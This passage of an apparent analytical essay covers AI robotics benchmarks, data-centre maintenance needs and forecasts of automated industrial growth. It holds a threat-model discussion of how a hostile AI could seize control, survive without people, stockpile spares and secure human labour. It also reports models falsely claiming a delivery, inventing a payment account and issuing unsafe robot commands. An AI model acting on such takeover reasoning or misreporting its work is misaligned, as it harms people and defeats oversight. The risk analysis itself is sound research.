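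| Task in simulation | Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits to form the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Solve an equation with blocks | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |

Astra often appeared to understand a task but lifted an object to the wrong height or approached it at a bad angle. While reaching for the next block, it knocked over the tower it was building. Examples lowered its success rate on a matched set of trials, from 23% to 18% with pictures of a successful attempt and to 13% with a written account of one.

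Astra was better at correcting itself. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it had picked up an object, and repeated them with its images or movements altered. It succeeded in all eight when they turned the images upside down. When they reversed the directions of its commands without telling it, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it noted that it had confused forwards with backwards. When they shifted every movement by about ten centimetres at random, it succeeded in three. The sample is small, but the results show a general-purpose model using feedback to control a body it had not been specially trained to operate.

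The team stopped the experiment on real robots before completing the official test because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. The score of 22.5% is therefore weak evidence of whether Astra could safely control a machine near people.

Two months earlier, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had tested language models on several robot bodies, including a robot arm and a real four-legged robot, in *Claude plays robotics*. Zhang and colleagues report that the models made increasing progress on parts of one set of arm tasks but fully completed at most 5.5% of them. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between 5.5% and 22.5% doesn't measure two months' progress.

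### Could a better planner pass the butter?

Andon Labs designed *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) to test language models on physical tasks that don't require manual dexterity. The models controlled a small wheeled robot with no arms. They chose simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo or going to a point on the map, and the robot's own software steered it around obstacles.

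One test required a robot to deliver butter within an office. Its parts included finding the parcels by the door, working out which one held the butter and waiting until the recipient had taken it. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of the trials. Three people who operated the robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance, averaged 95%.

In one part of the test, the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and the robot was supposed to notice and ask where they had gone. Every person did this, but no model ever did. One model, Grok 4, reported that the butter had arrived and drove the robot away to recharge six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up. A version of Gemini that Google had trained to reason about robots scored 27%, less than the ordinary version.

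Each model attempted each task only five times, so the scores for single tasks are very uncertain. Two successes in five, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Gemini's overall result of 12 successes in 30 is less uncertain and is clearly below the human result. Butter-Bench is good evidence that planning in a real building can be difficult for AI models even without delicate handling. But the models tested are more than a year old, so it is not good evidence that the best models of late 2026 still perform this poorly.

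### People who work with AI's help

AI might affect the physical world sooner by advising people than by controlling robots. *Project Fetch* (2025) split eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Both had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long and was the only one to make real progress towards having the dog fetch the ball by itself.

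Anthropic counted seven of eight tasks completed by the team with Claude and six by the team without it. The team without Claude did better at some of the manual control. There was only one team on each side, so a single good programmer could have produced much of the difference in speed.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) described a second round of *Project Fetch* in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming by itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports that there were three trials and that a researcher connected the laptop to the dog, typed the first instruction and approved commands. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude worked about 20 times faster than the previous year's best team, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

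The experiment shows that a large gain in software can leave the physical result almost unchanged. Claude could greatly speed up the programming because it had taken the human teams much of their time, but physically getting the dog to the ball did not become 20 times easier.

Hong and colleagues reported a larger test in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology laboratory work either with help from AI or with only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the work, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group, so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish.

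The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't rule out a useful effect either. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly four times as many as this one had. The trial also used models from mid-2025. A newer model might give better advice, though a novice would still have to learn to handle a pipette without contaminating the sample.

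### Can an AI run a shop?

In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and dealt with customers. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop's value fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800 in about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped making losses, although customers could still talk them into foolish deals.

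Profit is a demanding measure because a manager has to get many ordinary decisions right over several weeks and gets no credit for a good explanation. But this shop was unusual because many of its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the manager. People also did the physical work, so the results show more about judgement and record-keeping than about how well machines do physical tasks. In August 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) still compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

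### How errors add up over a hundred steps

Most useful jobs consist of many steps. If a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing shrinks with every step, so a robot that does each step fairly well may still rarely finish.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

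A demonstration of a single step shows little of this difference. Someone who watched ten attempts would probably see no failures, whether the robot's success rate was 99% or 99.9%. But in jobs of 100 steps, the robot with the 99% rate would fail nearly two jobs out of three, and the other about one in ten.

The same calculation shows why METR's measure, which is based on a 50% success rate, reveals little about reliability. A system needs a 99.3% success rate per step to finish half of its 100-step jobs. To finish 99% of them, it needs 99.99% per step, or about 69 times fewer mistakes.

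If a robot notices a failure and can safely try again, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99% with one retry and 99.9% with two. Two retries per step would raise its chance of finishing 100 steps from 0.003% to 90%. People also recover from mistakes this way, as when a cook picks up a dropped spoon and carries on.

But retrying only works if the robot notices the failure and the failure hasn't broken anything. If one failure in 20 goes unnoticed or does permanent damage, the robot's success rate can't rise above 99.4% per step, however often it retries after the others. That gives it about a 57% chance of finishing 100 steps. Beyond that point, better checking helps more than further retries, so ENPIRE's automatic judging is valuable in ordinary use as well as in training.

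### What would robots at work have to achieve?

Sales figures, such as the roughly 7,000 humanoid robots sold for work in 2025, don't show how many hours the machines run, how often they stop or how often a person takes over. California has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a human driver had to intervene. Humanoid robots have no comparable public record, so outsiders must rely mostly on demonstrations and what the makers choose to announce.

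How much labour a robot saves depends largely on how often a person has to intervene. Suppose a robot performs one task a minute for eight hours, and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure.

| Success per task | Failures per shift | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 5 |
| 99% | 5 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 500 |

A fleet of 3.3 million robots, which is as many as one of the largest data centres could plan for, would need about 66,000 human helpers on every shift at a 99% success rate and 6,600 at 99.9%. It would need more helpers if failures came in bursts, for example because a new kind of packaging made every robot fail at once.

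Getting from a good demonstration to that level of reliability can take a long time. Holson points out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Humanoids are also a safety problem because they need quick, powerful movements to keep their balance, and they fall over if they lose power. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which could be safe around people much sooner.

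### Minds or bodies?

Damon Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks control is what robots lack. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. Machines could do skilled work when people steered them remotely. Operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have also built structures under water and performed surgery. Binder argues that similar machines could do much more of the world's work if AI could replace the operator.

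He also thinks robots can manage without a perfect hand. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory designed for machines could attach a tool directly to a robot's arm, so the robot wouldn't need to grip it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, is much more doubtful about robot hands. In a 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he argued that companies cannot teach robots dexterity by training them on videos of people, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Researchers spent decades learning how to capture speech and images before AI mastered them, and nobody has collected touch data on a similar scale.

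The most useful evidence comes from tests in which people and AI used the same machine.

| Test | Best AI | People using the same robot |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, real arms, July 2026 | 12.8% | 100% |
| RoboDojo, simulation, September 2026 | 22.5% | 76% |
| Butter-Bench, October 2025 | 40% | 95% |

In all three, the machine could do far more than the AI made it do, which supports Binder. But test designers choose tasks that their robots can do, so the experts' perfect score with RoboDojo's arms does not show that those arms could repair a watch or change a baby's nappy. Binder himself says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that it was usually worse than sending someone.

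The evidence on whether robots need touch is mixed. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, yet they can turn a key and spread peanut butter. The model estimates force from wrist-camera images of the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread. Holson had expected such tasks to require touch. Surgeons also operated for many years through robots that gave them no force feedback.

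A surgeon, however, has spent a lifetime feeling soft things stretch and tear, and may need that experience to judge force by eye. This is a reasonable defence of Brooks's view, since the models learn mostly from images. Xiao and colleagues also found that signals from the gripper's motor were crucial for detecting slips and controlling grip in precise tasks. These signals provide a much cruder sense of touch than a human hand's, but the finding suggests that robots will need more than cameras for some work.

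Binder's argument also has a gap. He assumes an AI that can do every job a person can do remotely, and infers that it could operate machinery because some of those jobs already require real-time control and physical prediction. The conclusion follows, but he accepts that present systems are far from having that ability. Astra's reasoning is polished but its aim is poor, which shows that an AI can be excellent at much of the work people do on computers long before it can do all of it.

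In the jobs tested, the main bottleneck is control, which includes both guiding a finger and noticing that a colleague is missing. The robot's body probably matters more in work that depends on fine touch, and suitable robots are still scarce for every kind of work. Researchers could find out where better hands are needed by asking skilled electricians, cooks and nurses to do their normal work by remotely controlling a robot. A better AI would probably also fail at the tasks these experts couldn't do with the robot.

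The answer also affects how much warning people would get. If control is the bottleneck, a company could send a better model to every robot it had already sold, and they might all become far more capable in a day. If the bottleneck is the robots' hands, improvement would be slower because factories would have to make better hands for each robot.

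## How many people does a data centre need to keep running?

Until machines can do skilled physical work reliably, an AI system will need people to keep its hardware running. Some work at the data centre, but far more run power stations, chip factories, ports and mines. A hostile system would depend on all of them, so the number limits what it could do without endangering itself.

### What breaks inside the building

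A single chip seldom fails, but a large site has so many that failures are frequent. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the rate for Nvidia's H100 at about one failure per 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of use. At that rate, a site with a million H100s would have a failure about every three minutes, or 480 a day.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) list what went wrong while Meta trained a model on about 32,000 chips. Training was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The chips' memory was the most common cause, at 23%. Cooling faults caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but people were maintaining the cooling system.

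Such failures badly disrupt training because all the chips work in step. Meta's engineers estimate that with 100,000 chips, a failure would occur every 18 minutes and stop all work for ten minutes, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Letting the unaffected groups of chips continue raises this to 80%. A system that directed robots or workers would be less vulnerable, because each copy of the model would run on far fewer chips and a failure would stop only the copy using the broken chip.

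Many failures can be resolved by restarting the job, without any repair. *Leto* (2026) cites data from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of 256 chips, restarting resolved 73%. If the million-chip site fell between these two rates, 130 to 370 of its 480 daily failures would need more than a restart.

Plans for data centres in orbit give a rough idea of the labour needed, because robots there would have to do every job. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, assumes about 70 repairs a year per megawatt, plus 323 to 349 planned replacements of ageing parts. Including inspections, this work takes 560 to 700 robot-hours a year per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt data centre would need about 190 repairs a day. If people worked as fast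 as these robots, 300 to 400 full-time staff could do all the maintenance, though a real site would also need guards and managers.

The robots would have to be very reliable. Turyshev wants at most one job in a thousand to remain unfinished after retries, a change of tool and an attempt by a second robot. Even at that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would have about 400 unfinished jobs a year, more than one a day, for somebody else to handle.

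Better software speeds up repairs only if the parts are available. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where automation cut the average time to return a faulty server to use from 56 hours to five, assuming replacements were always ready. In practice, the wait depended mostly on when an outside firm could service the chips.

### How fast would an unattended site decay?

Microsoft has run a small data centre without hands-on maintenance. In *Project Natick*, the company sealed 864 servers in a steel vessel, sank it off Orkney in June 2018 and raised it two years later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, six of 855 servers failed under water, compared with eight of 135 in a parallel test on land. Microsoft thinks the failure rate was lower under water mainly because the vessel contained nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen,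 and because nobody was there to knock the equipment.

The counts are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft had planned for the vessel to run for up to five years without maintenance. But it used only 240 kilowatts, so it would take about 4,000 such vessels to match the power of Colossus 2. It also got its electricity from the Orkney grid. Microsoft has since given up the idea. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, said it was looking into robots for moving heavy servers but was "very cognizant that we need people".

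AI chips run hotter and under heavier load than most servers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 chip failures and 72 memory failures in 54 days. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, in Tom's Hardware, converts this to an annual failure rate of about 9%. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since a restart fixes some failures. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points to Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of the chips survived three years, which implies a loss of less than 2% a year. After six years, more than 90% of the coolest chips in that section still worked, compared with a little over 60% of the chips in the section's worst positions.

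The rate of decay also depends on whether the system can keep using a server in which one chip has died. With eight chips in each server and a constant failure rate, the surviving capacity would be:

| Chips lost per year | One dead chip disables | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Only itself | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 2% | The whole server | 85% | 62% | 45% |
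| 9% | Only itself | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 9% | The whole server | 47% | 10% | 2% |

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. If these rates are per server and nobody made repairs, 54% to 78% of the servers would still be working after a year, about the same range as in the two whole-server rows.

Network equipment lasts longer. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), about 0.05% of the switches that connect Alibaba's racks crash or develop a critical error each month. Cooling is more worrying because one pump can serve many chips. Turyshev assumes 1.6 pump failures a year per megawatt, which would be more than four a day in a one-gigawatt data centre. Spare pumps would cover the first failures, but they would run out without repairs.

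A system that expected to lose its human staff could prepare by running its chips cooler or storing spares. Turyshev's design loses 24 of its 200 computing units a year to random failures. Covering 20 years would take 480 spares, more than twice the number of units the site runs at once. Storing that many would be expensive but not absurd, and it would delay the need for a chip factory.

### From the power station to the quartz mine

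With power and cooling, an unattended site could therefore keep much of its capacity for several years, but it would probably lose its electricity much sooner. Grid operators have to match supply to demand second by second, and crews repair the lines after storms. Coal-fired power stations need regular trainloads of coal, and gas-fired ones need working pipelines. Without people, many stations would probably shut down within hours or days.

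A site could make its own power with solar panels. These produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a site as large as Colossus 2 would need almost four gigawatts of them and enormous batteries. The panels and batteries would degrade slowly, but they too would need cleaning and repair.

New chips require a much longer chain of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, has more than 80,000 employees. It prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Chip factories also need silicon, which its makers melt in crucibles of very pure quartz. Most of that quartz comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina.

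Ordinary engineering can also be a bottleneck. Theo Saville (2026) traces the supply chain of AI data centres to computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts, and warns that operators for these machines are becoming scarce. Parts must also reach the site, and Turyshev calculates that a gigawatt station in orbit would need 15 to 25 tonnes of deliveries a day.

The work that people do furthest from the data centre is usually the hardest to replace but the least urgent. These are rough estimates of how long a large site could manage if people stopped doing each kind of work:

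| Work that people do | Time before the site is in serious trouble |
|---|---|
| Supplying fuel and running the grid | Hours to weeks |
| Maintaining the cooling | Days to months |
| Replacing failed servers | Months to years |
| Making new chips | Several years, or longer with a stock of spares |
| Making machines and materials for chip factories | Longer still, as existing machines wear out |

### Why extinction needs self-sufficiency and takeover doesn't

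In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone for AI forecasting based on this dependence. She calls a population of AI systems completely self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, factories, power stations and robots. A system that could run a power station but has never had the chance doesn't qualify, because the power might fail before it had built the robots it needed.

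The systems would need constant repairs just to stay switched on. They could grow at first by rewriting their software so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once no more would fit, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch new chips, and build housing and power sources for them. Over centuries they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against dangers such as solar storms.

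Cotra chose the milestone partly because it is closely related to human extinction. If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would lose the people who keep them running. AI Impacts makes the same point against Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second, and calls such an attack suicide for the AI. Even a superintelligence that thought it could rebuild the supply chain would be risking its survival on skills it had never tested.

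AI Impacts adds that testing those skills would be hard to hide. An AI can conceal its intentions more easily than a chip factory.

As with Lee's secret robot army, this matters less if people want the factory. Cotra expects companies to automate chipmaking as fast as they can because it is profitable. If so, they would run the test themselves, in public, and a hostile system would only have to wait. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objects that the post leaves out obvious ways an AI could reduce its problems, such as stockpiling chips.

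Dependence on people restrains a system only if it cares about its own future and judges its abilities correctly. AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. A system that wrongly believed it could run without people could kill everyone and then break down.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and keep control even while people still did essential physical work. They could then use those people to build the missing factories and robots. In this scenario, the systems would become self-sufficient after the takeover and before any human extinction.

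In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction its goal, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support. His team found that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would then have to hunt down the survivors after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

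The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, by the group's figures, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The group argues that an AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any method and at any time.

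The reply is correct that a takeover requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the German army had soldiers to occupy the country and a home economy to supply them, and an AI would need substitutes for both.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance that it will exist within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee debated their forecasts in the magazine Asterisk in 2026.

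Lee bases his forecast partly on robots he has written about. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour, bring lunches to people at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability and low profit margins.

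Driverless cars took longer than expected for a different reason. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. Lee expects a similar delay for humanoid robots. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years after the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

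These are good precedents for machines that have to operate profitably among the public and expand city by city. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough, because the industry is lightly regulated and adopts new technology quickly. That is plausible for chip designers and data centres, but less so for power companies and mines, which have strict safety rules and decades-old equipment.

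Lee and Cotra disagree less about software. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks it would still lack the bodies. Cotra considers controlling the bodies the bigger obstacle, as it was for cars, and points out that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if good robots existed and production doubled every year.

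If robot production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the total built would reach about 10 million after ten years and 160 million after 14. Cotra's ten years could therefore be just enough if AI needs ten million bodies, but too short if it needs Lee's 100 million or more, unless production grew faster.

Lee accepts that production trends are fairly predictable once they begin, but objects that a count of robots doesn't show how long they last. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out is not worth buying. If ten million robots each broke down once a week and a person needed two hours to repair one, repairs would occupy 500,000 people full time. At one breakdown a year, fewer than 10,000 people could do it. Robots that could repair one another would need no human mechanics, but they now lack the dexterity to do so.

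He also expects most automation to leave people a small part of each job. A machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do most of a task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. Companies would automate 95% to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest. If people still did 1% of the work and output grew a hundredfold, the industry would employ as many people as before.

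Lee therefore sees humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, he will conclude that people are still essential. If humanoids multiply rapidly, even with mediocre hands, that would suggest he was wrong. Cotra would also count specialised machines, as long as they took over more of the chain.

### A chip factory without its staff

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

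Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the specialists' work is profitable. She added that the systems may also be much better at learning, so they could read the manuals, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable a factory without staff would be. It would save wages but might not produce chips any faster, and he assumes that most of the routine work is already automated. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new factories outside Taiwan. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that building more factories would be very profitable, but wondered whether the bottleneck was the Taiwanese experts' know-how, which an AI would find hardest to acquire.

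The thought experiment is a strong argument against an AI that has only read the textbooks, but a weaker one against an AI that has helped to run the factories for years, which would not have to rediscover what its records contained. The time available also depends on how quickly the chips fail. If 9% failed each year, the AI could still use 39% of them after ten years, provided it had power and could use each chip separately. It could then survive a slow restart of chipmaking, though fewer copies of it could work on the problem each year.

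Collier raised a harder problem, which is that many of the thousands of other components bring in too little money for anyone to train a special AI to make them. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, which she expects to learn a broad range of physical tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and write software at about the same time. Her forecast depends heavily on this, because without them the last few unprofitable jobs could keep the whole supply chain dependent on people.

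### How many people are still essential?

A data centre is self-sufficient when no people are essential to keeping it running. Cotra and Lee both guess that tens of millions are essential today. Cotra expects the lower numbers between today's figure and zero to matter more for policy than reaching zero.

She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but that only thousands of them might have to be human. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, even if they only followed an AI's instructions, because the last awkward tasks are as scattered as the telephone poles and Chilean mine in his examples. He is unsure of the figure.

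Suppose keeping a data centre running now takes 30 million people. Automating 99% of their work would still leave 300,000. Getting down to 3,000 would mean automating 99.99%, and that kind of improvement took Waymo a long time.

The number of people needed affects how a hostile system could obtain their labour. If it needed ten million, it would have to control about one person in 800 worldwide, including many with rare skills. They would be spread across many countries, and strikes or sabotage by a few could cut off the supply of an essential part. If it needed only a thousand, or one person in eight million, it could pay them lavishly or guard them in a few places, and it might find that many willing to help. Cotra therefore worries about the number falling long before it reaches zero.

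Nobody has measured how many people a data centre needs to keep running. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole production chain and record what people and machines do at each stage. They could start with how automated TSMC and the power stations are, then work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. Repeating the survey would show how fast the number of people needed was falling.

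Such a survey would have to count the people needed to keep each supplier running, as well as AI's share of their working hours. If a copper mine employs 500 people and 1% of its copper goes into AI hardware, AI's share of the hours is equivalent to five miners. But five people could not run the mine, so the number that matters for a strike or a takeover might be several hundred. That number would be lower if a smaller mine or scrap metal could supply the copper. The survey would also need to specify a time period, because a data centre can go a year without chipmakers but needs electricity constantly.

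The best evidence would come from leaving a plant alone and measuring how much it still produced, as Microsoft did with its servers. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines first produce anything at all in an industry without people. She says no major industry has reached it, because output in all of them would fall to zero if the people left. She warns that this point will be easy to miss, at least in AI research, because a company has no reason to send its staff home when the machines could barely do the work without them.

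## How fast could automated industry grow?

An industry that can run without people can use part of its output to build more of itself. Robots make parts for new robots and build the factory where those robots will work, and the larger workforce finishes the next one sooner. Today this loop is incomplete because a company that doubles its machines usually needs more people to run them, and industry can't produce workers the way it produces machines.

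Forethought calls the resulting growth an "industrial explosion" and divides it into three stages. In the first, AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise output about tenfold before people reached the limits of how efficiently they can work. In the second, robots and other machines would take over all physical work, including building more machines. A network of factories would supply one another with parts and equipment, as industry does now, so no single robot would need to copy itself. In the third, molecule-sized machines would multiply even faster, because small things take less time to build.

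Forethought expects this growth to start later and go more slowly than the automation of thinking. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies immediately, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought's preferred way to estimate how fast robots could multiply once they did all the work is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion to produce $2.6 trillion of value (Forethought misprints both figures as billions). If they had produced only more buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in 5.4/2.6, or about two years. This ignores the cost of labour, but automated factories could run day and night. Forethought thinks better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor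 of two to four, and its final estimate is a year or less.

Forethought also calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because rapid growth would require new factories, which would have to earn back their cost in about a year instead of ten. It then shortens the estimate to about a year by assuming that AI does the thinking people now do to build each robot.

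The payback calculation relies on today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Forethought gives it less weight for other reasons, but its estimates of the doubling time still range from around a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### From years to weeks

Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to build. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant fraction each time production doubles. Across the economy, production has to double about three times for costs to halve. Forethought guesses that robots would need one to five doublings. If each robot takes half as much effort to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

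Suppose the number of robots first doubles in a year, and that costs and the doubling time both halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. If the pattern continued, the number would become infinite after six years, so the pattern has to end before then.

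Forethought puts the fastest plausible doubling time for machines at days or weeks, based on biology: fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez a similar argument. Grass doubles every few weeks using sunlight and a little water, and algae double in a few hours, so in his view a robot economy could in principle grow as fast. He treats these rates as upper bounds and expects growth to be much slower at first.

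There would be enough sunlight for a great many doublings. Forethought calculates that 5% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far, if each robot used 100 watts, like a human body.

But rats and grass do not have to make steel, motors or chips, so Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is more informative. Its section on energy describes a power system of solar panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. The system only has to last a year, and it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder calculates that such a system could double in about 16 days at the fastest. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and he accepts that robots and chips might limit growth more than energy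 does because their supply chains are longer.

### Could car factories make the robots?

Kokotajlo suggests that automated industry could start quickly by converting car factories, because cars and robots need similar parts and materials. A company with superintelligence would buy the factories or partner with their owners. The converted factories would make humanoid robots, factory robots, self-driving vehicles, mining and construction machines, and machine tools for the next factories. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd thinks converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years, although he says it could take much longer.

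*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how long it takes to convert a factory to make a different product. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A new factory usually takes at least two years in Western countries, so conversion could save more than a year there. It would save little time in China, where a new factory can be ready in six to nine months.

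The factories would also need parts. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. The world now makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. That is roughly 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surges at the end of 2027, makers could plausibly reach five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million would take about 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas.

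That is far short of a billion. Readers of the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?* pointed out that people would still want cars and that a robot has more motors and joints than a car. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run everything, and they leave out robots that help build robots. A superintelligence might beat their figures, but it would still have to wait for the first new reducer factories.

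### An economy with two industries

Robots are only one product of an industrial economy. How fast the whole economy could grow depends on how quickly all its industries can supply one another. An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate this growth rate.

Suppose machines do all the work. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory makes two new machines a year, each from 15 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year. The planner has 100 machines to divide between the two industries.

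| Machines in steelworks | Machines in factories | Steel per year (tonnes) | New machines per year | Increase after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 67 | 57 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 80 | 70 |
| 70 | 30 | 1,400 | 60 | 50 |

The 60–40 split is best because the steelworks then make exactly as much steel as the factories can use. More machines in the factories would need more steel than the steelworks could make, and fewer would leave some steel unused.

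The growth rate also follows from the work that goes into each machine. Building one takes half a year of a machine's time in the factory, and making its steel takes 15/20, or three-quarters, of a year in the steelworks. One machine can therefore produce 1/1.25, or 0.8, machines a year. After subtracting wear, the growth rate is

1/(1/2 + 15/20) − 0.1 = 0.7 per year.

If new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2/0.7, or almost exactly a year.

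Delays slow this down, because the machines that start work today come from an earlier and smaller economy. If installing each machine takes T years, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = 0.8e⁻ᵍᵀ − 0.1.

A six-month delay reduces g to about 0.52 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.3 years. With a one-year delay, doubling takes 1.6 years.

### What 402 industries imply

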